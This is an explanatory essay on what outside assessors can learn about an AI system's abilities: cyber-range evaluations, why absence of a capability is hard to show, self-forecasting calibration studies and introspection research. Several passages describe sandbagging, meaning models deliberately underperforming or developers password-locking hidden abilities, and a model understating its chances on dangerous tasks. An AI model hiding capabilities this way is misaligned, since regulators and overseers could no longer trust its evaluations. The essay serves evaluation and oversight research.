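# An AI system's internal state as evidence to outsiders of what it can do

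## What does an outside party need to know about an AI system's abilities, and what can it be shown?

Assessors are outside parties that have to judge what an AI system can do. They include regulators deciding whether a company may release a system, auditors checking the company's safety claims, and customers who want to know what a product could do on their own networks. Most of the systems they judge are large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An assessor can watch such a system at work and may also receive evidence about its internal state, meaning everything inside the system that determines what it does next.

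Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack on an industrial plant, and the regulator asks how anyone knows. The developer will most likely answer that somebody asked the model to do it and the model failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a result of this kind in April 2026. AISI uses two "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes them as a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, took over the corporate network, "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete the industrial range, "Cooling Tower".

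AISI did not treat that failure as support for the developer's claim. The model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the range, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI had also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model's performance on the ranges was still improving at the cap. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint has different weights, so its success does not prove that the April version had the ability. Still, if a regulator had written "Mythos Preview cannot do this" in April, the statement would have been false by May.

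### Capability and observed performance

A system's capability on a task is the highest success rate it can reach under any conditions that the assessor counts as realistic. Conditions include the prompt, tools, token budget and number of tries. Observed performance is the success rate in one test, under one set of conditions. Leaving chance aside, it can't exceed the system's capability, so a test score is a lower bound on capability. An upper bound is a level that the evidence shows the system does not exceed. Establishing one requires a claim about every realistic set of conditions, including those nobody tried.

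*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, defines "capability" differently. It counts a capability as present when a model's average performance over a range of similar queries and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. An average is a sensible measure for someone buying a dependable product, but it is the wrong one for a regulator worried about attackers, because an attacker can try a hundred prompts and keep the one that works.

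The same paper separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal numbers while it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through training. Whether this distinction matters depends on *C*. A thief who has stolen the weights can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on a small set of chosen examples, so the thief may need only a few days to add an ability that is absent for a customer who can only type into a chat window. A claim that the model cannot do something is therefore incomplete until someone writes down what *C* contains.

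A model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They raised the token budgets to between ten and a thousand times the usual level, let each model resubmit its answer up to 999 times per attempt, and used software to condense earlier work so long attempts could continue. They also drew on AISI's cyber results. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, and newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets.

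AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in one cyber suite went unsolved until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens, and that no model tested finished the cyber task The Last Ones on less than 30 million. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, with no change to the models, increased the estimate for the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

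A curve that is still rising when the test stops does not show a model's ceiling, and a flat curve may not show it either. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. That may be the true limit, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that a plateau can also come from features of the test, such as a cap on the number of turns, a timeout, poor handling of long texts, or too little chance to revise. They kept their own techniques simple and did not tailor them to each benchmark, so even their highest scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

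Lower bounds need careful wording too. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) proposes checking such inferences by identifying exactly what is claimed and what the test measured, then seeing whether the two match. The brief is mainly about inflated claims, such as a company inferring "graduate-level reasoning" from multiple-choice questions, but the check works just as well on modest-sounding ones. In the regulator's case the two don't match, because the claim covers attacks on industrial plants in general and the test covered only one simulated plant, one version of the model and one token budget.

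### Why "cannot" is harder to establish than "can"

This difficulty is older than AI and familiar to people who verify treaties. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues on agreements between states, describes an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can convince others that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, just as the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. A state that wants to convince others that it lacks the capability has no equivalent demonstration and can only accumulate evidence.

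The asymmetry between showing that an ability is present and showing that it is absent is sharpest for a single model. One success proves the ability, provided that the success is genuine and the model did not find a leaked answer or get help from a person. The ability may be unreliable, but 3 successes in 10 attempts may be enough for an attacker who can try again. Failures, however many, are evidence only about the conditions that somebody tested, and there are far too many possible prompts to test them all. Even under fixed conditions, a model's output is partly random, so after a run of failures statistics can put an upper limit on the remaining chance of success but cannot show that it is zero.

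Harack and colleagues describe three ways in which verifiers cope. They anchor the process in declarations, because a finite list of declared sites and activities is something an inspector can check. They search in parallel for omissions and inconsistencies, which also deters cheating. And they exploit inputs that exist in known, finite amounts. If a country has a certain number of AI chips, and inspectors can account for most of what those chips did, the remainder limits the size of any secret project. (The authors concede that secret chip production would upset this sum.)

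Declarations and cross-checks are fairly easy to apply to an individual model. A developer can declare which version it has submitted, how it trained it and which tools come with it, and an assessor can look for contradictions. The accounting of finite inputs works poorly for abilities, because they don't use each other up the way jobs use up a chip's time. A full record of what a model does well therefore doesn't limit what other abilities might be hidden. The nearest equivalent in the Oxford report is a cap on the size of models, set somewhat below the smallest model that could plausibly pose a serious threat. That would limit ability by restricting an input, without relying on tests of the model's outputs. But the cap is based on public knowledge of what small models can do, and a developer with a secret improvement in its methods could be well ahead of that.

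### Elicitation and sandbagging

When a model fails a task, the assessor wants to know whether the model was unable to do it. Assessors try to find out through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out a model's full performance. The large budgets and repeated submissions in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments are forms of elicitation, as is fine-tuning a model on examples of the task. Ordinary users also elicit abilities. Harack and colleagues observe that people often keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release, so they hold that a capability evaluation always gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, never an upper bound.

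All this assumes that the obstacle is a poor test, but a model may also be sandbagging, which means hiding a capability by underperforming in an evaluation. The model may do this on its own, or a developer may have trained it to. Harack and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model with forbidden abilities and locks them behind a password, so that the model performs unremarkably for anyone who does not type it. More tokens and better prompts may then fail to reveal the abilities. Fine-tuning may fail too, in their view, because it strengthens traces of an ability that already show in the model's behaviour, and a good enough lock might leave no traces. They treat this as an open question, and they are also unsure whether skilled inspectors with full access would catch such a lock without extensive experiments on how the developer's training method performs on other data.

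### What internal state consists of

Outputs alone are weak evidence that an AI system can't do something, so an outside party may reasonably ask to look inside it. For a language model, "inside" can mean several things.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces. The model uses them to process every input in a long series of multiplications and additions, and they normally stay the same while it runs. The activations are the intermediate results of this arithmetic for a particular input. The model computes new activations for each token and converts the final ones into probabilities for the next token.

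Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the trace works as scratch paper. Memory is text that the surrounding software stores and later feeds back to the model, such as notes from earlier sessions. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the software replaced the earlier part of an attempt with the model's own summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens.

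An AI system's abilities also depend on its configuration, which includes the developer's standing instructions, settings such as the token budget, and, most importantly, tools and permissions. A model uses a tool by writing a command, which other software executes if the permissions allow it. With a command line and a network connection, a model can break into a computer, but in a chat window with no tools, the same model can only describe how to do so.

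Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, sort the details of an AI system into its identity (architecture, weights, version and any fine-tuning) and its operational context (means of access, settings, tools, budget and hardware). An assessor needs to record both, because a finding about one combination may not hold for another. Mythos Preview's weights changed while its product name stayed the same. Tools are even easier to change, since a developer can add one without changing the weights.

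### How internal state reaches an outsider

Getting AI developers to supply evidence that outsiders can check became a research programme around 2020. That year, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the findings of an April 2019 workshop in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They objected that companies were adopting ethics principles that nobody outside could hold them to, and proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that can be tested against evidence and argument. Their proposals ranged from third-party audits and incident sharing to interpretability research and secure hardware. They focused mainly on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy, and acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified. Claims that a system lacks an ability fit awkwardly into this programme. They are falsifiable, since one success refutes them,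 but they are harder to confirm.

Information about a system's internal state can reach an assessor by four routes, which differ mainly in whom the assessor has to trust.

The easiest way to find out what a system can do is to ask it. A model's self-report is its own statement about its abilities, behaviour or internal state, for example that it cannot write a certain piece of attack code or that it has a one-in-five chance of completing a given task. To rely on a self-report, the assessor has to trust nearly everyone involved. The model must have accurate information about its abilities and report it faithfully. The developer must not have trained or instructed the model to give a convenient answer. The operator of the service must be passing on replies from the right system.

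A tool can instead read information from the system without questioning it. One such tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. The assessor then relies on the people who built the probe and picked its training examples rather than on what the model writes. Their choices matter because a probe can detect something that merely tends to accompany the property. If the developer records and supplies the activations, the assessor relies on the developer too. A reasoning trace is between self-report and readout, because software records it automatically but the model writes the words.

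In direct inspection, the assessor runs its own tests on the system, examines the weights and perhaps fine-tunes them. Assessors differ greatly in how much access they get. An assessor with full access relies mostly on its own competence, but it still depends on the developer to confirm that these are the weights of the system actually in use. Competence is also a serious limit. Harack and colleagues judge that verifying compliance with some rules is far from trivial, even with access to the model, its training inputs and snapshots from its training.

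The last route is a proof that certifies a fact about the system. Harack and colleagues stress that digital evidence ordinarily depends on many layers of equipment and software. Anyone who believes a test score on a web page is also trusting the chips, the operating system and the network behind it. With certain cryptographic proofs, however, an assessor has to trust only its own computer and the underlying mathematics, and can check the proof without knowing anything about the machine that produced it. Signed statements from secure chips about what they have run still depend on the chip's manufacture and supply chain, and Harack and colleagues warn against relying on such hardware when a capable state has unrestricted physical access to it.

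Even a flawless proof establishes only the specific fact being proved. For example, it might show that a model with a specific set of weights failed Cooling Tower on a budget of 100 million tokens. The regulator could then be sure of that failure, but would know no more than AISI did in April about what the model could do with a larger budget or a better prompt.

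## Can a model predict which tasks it will succeed at?

A model can report on its own ability by forecasting whether it will succeed at a task. An assessor can describe the task, ask the model how likely it is to succeed, and compare the answer with what happens when the model tries. Confidence stated after the attempt is different because it is about a finished piece of work, which the model can check for mistakes. An assessor who hopes to avoid running a dangerous task needs a forecast made beforehand.

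### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two models each try ten tasks and solve five. The first states 90% confidence on every task. The second states 95% on the tasks it solves and 85% on the tasks it fails, which also averages 90%. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. The two models are equally badly calibrated, because both are overconfident by an average of 40 percentage points.

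The two models differ completely in discrimination, which is how well stated confidence separates the tasks a model solves from those it fails. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gave a randomly chosen solved task higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, counting a tie as half. The first model gives every task the same confidence, so it gets 0.5, the same as guessing, while the second gets a perfect 1.0.

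The second model is far more useful to an assessor, who can learn from its record to read 95% as "yes" and 85% as "no". No correction helps with the first model, because its answers never vary. Some studies also report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The first model gets 0.41 and the second 0.36. A model that stated 50% every time would score 0.25, better than either, despite having no discrimination.

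### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) named the two kinds of confidence in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct after it has produced that answer. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it produces an answer.

To get P(True), the researchers showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to each reply. This worked better when they first showed the model worked examples, or several other answers it had generated to the same question. To get P(IK), they added an extra output to the network and trained it on trivia questions that the model had already tried 30 times each. P(IK) was therefore read from this trained output rather than stated by the model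 in words.

On new trivia questions, the largest model (52 billion parameters) reached an AUROC of 0.86 and was well calibrated. Without further training, its AUROC on other kinds of task was 0.93 for arithmetic, 0.69 for writing Python functions, 0.62 for school maths word problems and 0.61 for completing passages of text. Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor, and the forecasts were mostly too low. When the researchers trained the model on all four task types other than word problems, its AUROC on word problems rose to 0.75. Forecasts were best where somebody had already collected the model's results on similar tasks.

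P(IK) also changed with the information the model was given. For a question about which US state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer before the question. A forecast of ability should rise in this case, because a model can do more when it has the right document.

### Forecasts before an attempt

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to state their forecasts in words. Their first experiment used Llama, GPT and Claude models and 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The prompt told each model not to solve the problem yet, warned that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake, and asked for only a percentage. The model attempted the task in a separate run. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning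 because a reasoning model could have worked out the whole solution before giving its forecast.

Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC. Models with greater general ability did not reliably make better forecasts, except within the Claude family, where stronger models were less overconfident and appeared better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Even so, most Claude models were worse at this than several Llama and GPT models.

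The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) ran a similar test on GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, and on two small models of about 9 billion parameters. The tasks involved operating a computer through a command line. Each model forecast its chance of success from the task description alone, and the researchers measured its success rate over 32 attempts per task. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 on the harder one. The small models were off by 22 to 41 points. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, forecast an 88% chance of success on a task that it failed all 32 times.

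Even when a model overestimates its success rate, its forecast isn't a safe upper bound on what it can do, as the results for GLM-5.2 show. On the easier benchmark, it solved 72.8% of tasks per attempt and overestimated this rate by 13 points, so its average forecast was about 86%. Given 32 attempts at each task, it solved 92% of them at least once. The forecast therefore understated what an attacker could achieve with 32 attempts and the ability to recognise a successful one.

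### Learning from failure

A model's forecasts might improve once it has seen its own record. Barkan and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by offering each model nine contracts in a row. A contract paid $1 if the model wrote correct code for a Python task and cost $1 if the code failed. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. Its earlier decisions, code and results stayed in its input, and the instructions included a note that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence.

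The researchers drew on 271 tasks that every model then in the study had solved and 193 that every model had failed. The experiment used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts once, so half of the contracts at every position were solvable. A model that accepted every contract or none would make no money on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

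All the models remained overconfident, with average forecasts above 50% even after repeated failures, but some became much better at choosing which contracts to accept. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed and earned roughly nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 gained the most, while Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, did worse than every Sonnet.

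Even the models that made money hardly got better at telling good contracts from bad. They must have had some of this ability all along, because the average contract was worth zero and declining contracts at random would have earned nothing. Failure mainly made them more cautious. The models' choices also closely followed their stated percentages, with each model tending to accept a contract when its forecast was above a certain threshold and decline when it was below. This does not show whether the percentages drew on the models' internal state.

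The choice of tasks probably made the contracts easier to judge. The set included only tasks that all the original models could do or that none of them could, and excluded the 676 tasks on which the models differed. A model could therefore do well by recognising what language models in general find hard, without any information specific to itself.

### Forecasts during and after an attempt

A model learns more about a task as it works, so its forecast should improve. The third experiment by Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs to fix. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task. It gave a new estimate after every call and a final one after submitting its work.

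At the end, only four of the ten models were significantly better than after the first call at telling tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Its confidence first rose quickly on the tasks it would solve, which improved the AUROC. Then its confidence gradually rose on the tasks it would fail, and the AUROC dropped below its starting value. The reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse, although the researchers had expected training in reasoning to help.

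Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three slightly newer models on 100 harder repair tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards, it could examine the finished repair.

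| Model | Tasks solved | Average confidence after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

These AUROCs are uncertain because they come from only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex before the attempt runs from 0.50 to 0.75, and none of the drops from before to after is statistically significant. Still, discrimination fell in all three models after the attempt, when they had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair raises the reviewing model's confidence, whereas without one the model has to consider how hard the task is. In one example, the forecast before the attempt was 45%, because the model was uncertain about a technical detail it could not look up. The reviewing copy then read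 the repair, which was wrong, and put the chance of success at 82%.

Confidence usually fell during the work, unlike that of the Sonnet models in the earlier study. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, 10 points below its true success rate. The drop was almost no help in predicting which tasks would fail, since confidence fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded than on those that failed.

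Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so calibration improved but the model got no better at telling the two apart. A simple statistical adjustment of the original estimates, fitted to the known results, produced much better calibration than the bug hunt. Asking several models is not a reliable check either. Before the attempts, the three models agreed on whether a repair would succeed for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

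AUROCs from long tasks can also look better than they should. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that successful and failed attempts tend to differ in length. If researchers pool the estimates from all steps, a formula that lowers confidence at every step can therefore score well without any information about the agent. In a test on 64 tasks, an untrained agent had a pooled AUROC of 0.78 even though its first estimate was exactly 50% on every task. Barkan and colleagues avoided this pooling by calculating the AUROC separately at each step.

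### Training a model to assess itself

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to better predict which problems they could solve. Before working on a problem, a model had to decide whether to attempt it or delegate it to a stronger system. With prompting alone, every model they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 models, chose to attempt more problems than it could answer correctly.

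For training, the researchers needed a record of what the model could do, so they had each original model attempt every problem five times. They labelled an open-ended maths problem "solve" if the model answered it correctly at least once. For multiple-choice science they required three correct answers, because a model can guess one by luck. What counts as being able to solve a problem depends on these thresholds. For example, a model with a 20% chance of getting a maths problem right on each attempt has a 67% chance of getting the "solve" label for it.

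The researchers then compared two ways of training models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce the correct label, either on its own or after a written explanation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation, makes a decision, and receives a reward if the decision matches the label. Neither method gives credit for solving the problems.

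Supervised training on labels alone destroyed much of the ability that the models were supposed to assess. On average, they kept 33.7% of their original accuracy in maths and 19.9% in science. One model with 7 billion parameters kept 2.1% in maths and 0.6% in science. This could happen because a model uses the same weights to assess tasks and to solve them, and the training changed those weights without any check on the solving.

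Yang and colleagues followed the process in a model with 4 billion parameters. As label-only training continued, the model's decisions agreed more and more with the original labels, which reflected what it could do earlier. But its accuracy on the science problems collapsed, and its decisions agreed less with new labels based on what it could now do.

Models trained with reinforcement learning kept about all of their accuracy on average and made the best self-assessments in most comparisons. Models given supervised training with written explanations kept an intermediate 83% to 90% of their accuracy on average. Training a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) or a probe to make the assessment, while leaving the weights used for solving unchanged, protected the solving ability. However, the assessments were less accurate than those from reinforcement learning.

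An assessor who receives a model trained to report its abilities should therefore ask when the developer last measured those abilities. If that was before the training, a report of "I can't do this" may seem honest but be wrong about the model in use. The report may also be right only because the training removed the ability, in which case it isn't evidence about what the original weights can do.

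The study also shows that a model can be accurate on average but judge individual tasks poorly. One model trained on a stronger model's explanations chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, fewer than the 81.8% it would have got right by choosing "solve" every time. The same model trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

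Some of the skill carried over to new subjects. Training on maths or science improved decisions about 722 programming problems, and those decisions matched the model's own success more closely than they matched another model's. The smallest model's score rose from 0.36 to 0.64 at best, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both kinds of decision count equally, so it still made many mistakes. The study did not train any model close in size to the most capable ones.

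### What a good average is worth to an assessor

If a model is well calibrated on average, an assessor can estimate how many tasks of a familiar kind it will complete. For example, a customer could learn how many of next month's thousand software faults the model will probably fix. The estimate holds as long as the mix of tasks and the conditions stay the same.

A regulator worried about a few dangerous tasks learns much less from average calibration. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks are dangerous. A model forecasts an 80% chance of success on the ordinary tasks and succeeds on 80% of them. On the dangerous tasks, it forecasts 1% and succeeds 60% of the time. Its average forecast is 79.2% and its overall success rate is 79.8%, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated even though its forecasts for the dangerous tasks are far too low. These figures would be the same whether the model made an honest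 mistake or understated its chances on purpose.

The obvious remedy, checking the dangerous tasks separately, takes many attempts. Ten failures in ten independent attempts are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of nearly 26%. To support a forecast of 1% or less, an assessor would need about 300 attempts under the same conditions with no successes.

All the experiments above used problems that software could mark, by running tests on the code or comparing an answer with a known one. Some tasks cannot be checked this way. Assessors cannot let a model make 300 attempts to disable a working power station, and results from a simulated one depend on how well it matches the real thing. Without outcomes, they cannot calculate calibration or an AUROC. They would have to assume that a model's good record of predicting its success on checkable tasks carries over.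 Kadavath and colleagues could test that assumption because they had the answers to all their tasks, and the AUROC of the same trivia-trained predictor ranged from 0.93 on arithmetic to 0.61 on completing passages.

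## Do a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state?

If a model's forecasts draw on something about the model itself, its good forecasting record is more likely to carry over to tasks that nobody can check. But they may not, since a model in the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues could have done well just by knowing what is hard for language models in general. Researchers call it introspection when a model gets information about itself from its internal state rather than from text.

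### How a true report can be weak evidence

Suppose a model states that it is bad at three-digit multiplication, and tests confirm it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to separate two cases. If the model received many corrections to its multiplication during training, any other system given those corrections could reach the same conclusion. If it received none, the statement may have come from the model's internal state. An assessor would want to know which case applies, because statements based only on training feedback provide no information about skills that the feedback didn't cover.

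A model's statement about itself can also come from its training text. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted stock phrases in the text that developers use to train small open models. "I don't have access" occurs about 100 times per billion tokens in one large collection of general text, and about 730 times per billion in the example dialogues that developers later use to turn such a model into an assistant. A model trained on those dialogues may write that it has no access to a tool because the assistants in them often wrote such things, and it might do so even on a computer where the tool is installed.

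A model's statement about itself can also be accurate because of information in the prompt. The model that Kadavath and colleagues tested was right to raise its forecast of answering correctly when the prompt included a helpful Wikipedia article, but anyone who read the prompt would have raised their forecast too.

### What a report has to satisfy

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed four criteria for introspection, which Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, adopt:

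- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different report.
- Internality: this dependence runs through the inside of the model and not through text it has already written. A model that writes a muddled answer, rereads it and then reports confusion fails here, since anyone could have read the muddle.
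- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the state as a state of its own. An activation that merely makes the word "bread" more likely, so that the model writes "bread", does not count.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a proposal by Song and colleagues that a model's report must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This advantage is called privileged access. Song and colleagues' test case was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A model can write a paragraph, notice how erratic it is and infer that the temperature is high. The temperature did cause the report, but a second model that reads the same paragraph may do just as well, in which case the assessor gains nothing by asking the first.

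Singh and colleagues think introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and a second-order representation, one that is about another representation. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations passes a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable, and no outsider could match it from the text alone, but it contains nothing that represents the activations as the system's own.

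An assessor can be less strict, because a threshold rule that reliably detects tampering is useful whatever philosophers call it. But relying on such a rule becomes a problem when the assessor wants to trust reports on matters nobody has checked, because a rule that works for one kind of disturbance may be useless for another.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Binder and colleagues tested for privileged access by having two models predict the same model's behaviour. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, for example, what the second character of its output would be if it had to continue a certain sentence, or whether its next number would be even if it had to continue a sequence of numbers. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then gave it the real prompt in a separate run and compared its output with its prediction.

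Before fine-tuning, the models predicted behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Llama was then fine-tuned on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, was fine-tuned on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On six datasets held back from training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

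Llama also got better at predicting how often its answers would have a given property, although its training examples showed only its most likely answer and not how often it gave others. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, its predictions of the second letter should be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Binder and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies. On one dataset of animal names, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced this error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training for cross-prediction reduced it only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

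The researchers then changed the model's behaviour to see whether its predictions would change too. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had been relying on memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have continued to match the old behaviour.

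The ability was limited. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give in to a user who asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, meaning it internally computes what it would output and then extracts the property it was asked about. That would explain the failures, because a model can't work out a whole film review internally before writing its first token.

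GPT-4o may not have been a strong enough comparison for Llama. Models that resemble each other may predict each other well, and Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports that Song and colleagues, in a separate study of judgements about language, found that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report. Comparing Llama with a nearly identical model trained on Llama's answers would have been a harder test.

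Newer models show an advantage on tasks about themselves without special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks. A model has to predict a particular word of its coming response, predict which side it will take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it, identify which of several paraphrased questions led to one of its answers, and recover a secret word from clues that another copy of itself wrote. Across the four tasks, models generally did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021). However, the other models had not trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, so they had less information about it than GPT-4o had about Llama.

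The dilemma task is the most interesting for an assessor because the model decides only after long reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its eventual choices better than its snap answers to the same dilemmas did. Naphade and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When they asked for a prediction, the model's attention (the weighting of which parts of the text influence the next step) spread more widely over the dilemma in one late layer. Copying this pattern into a run with the plain question reproduced 23.9% of the change in the answer. They conjecture that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the request for a prediction may only have made the model process the dilemma more thoroughly, which doesn't require any information about itself.

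### Answers that the input gives away

Other researchers have asked models to report directly on their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model a series of sentences, each with a label calculated from the model's activations, and asked it to label new sentences. Labeling these correctly looks like introspection because the labels depend on the model's internal state.

Singh and colleagues showed that the sentences themselves contained enough information to predict the labels. The sentences described everyday actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", and one set of labels closely followed whether the action was wrong. The researchers scrambled the original right-and-wrong markings before calculating these labels from the activations. The new labels still described a definite pattern in the activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences,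 and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. Another set of labels was based on the main way in which activations varied between sentences. A simple classifier predicted these labels as well as the model or better, using only the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before the model starts to process the text.

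Singh and colleagues got a similar result with a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model must report how strongly it represents a fact from its training relative to a false claim in the prompt (Paris versus Rome as the capital of France, for example). For Gemma 3 27B, a classifier given only the embeddings of "France" and "Rome" got 57% of one type of label right, compared with 48% for the model itself. The classifier's input contained no information about whether there was a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that it used something as simple as how common the names are.

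### Can a model notice a change to its activations?

Lindsey's concept injection experiment avoids this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only the activations. The researcher finds a vector (a list of numbers) for a concept such as volcanoes by recording the model's activations on a request about volcanoes and subtracting the average for other words. In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that only some trials will include an implanted "thought". On those trials, the researcher adds the vector to the activations. The researcher then asks the model whether it notices anything.

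Anthropic's Claude models sometimes reported that a concept had been injected into their internal state, and occasionally named the concept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The prompt alone did not show which trials had an injection, so correct detection involves, by design, privileged access to the model's internal state.

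It is less clear what exactly the models detected. Hahami and colleagues found that an injection can make a model more likely to answer "yes" in general, which would by itself raise the detection rate. Singh and colleagues objected more broadly that every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a model that reacted to anything unusual would get the same score. They therefore added "gaslight" trials, which changed the prompt and left the activations alone. In these trials, the user told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

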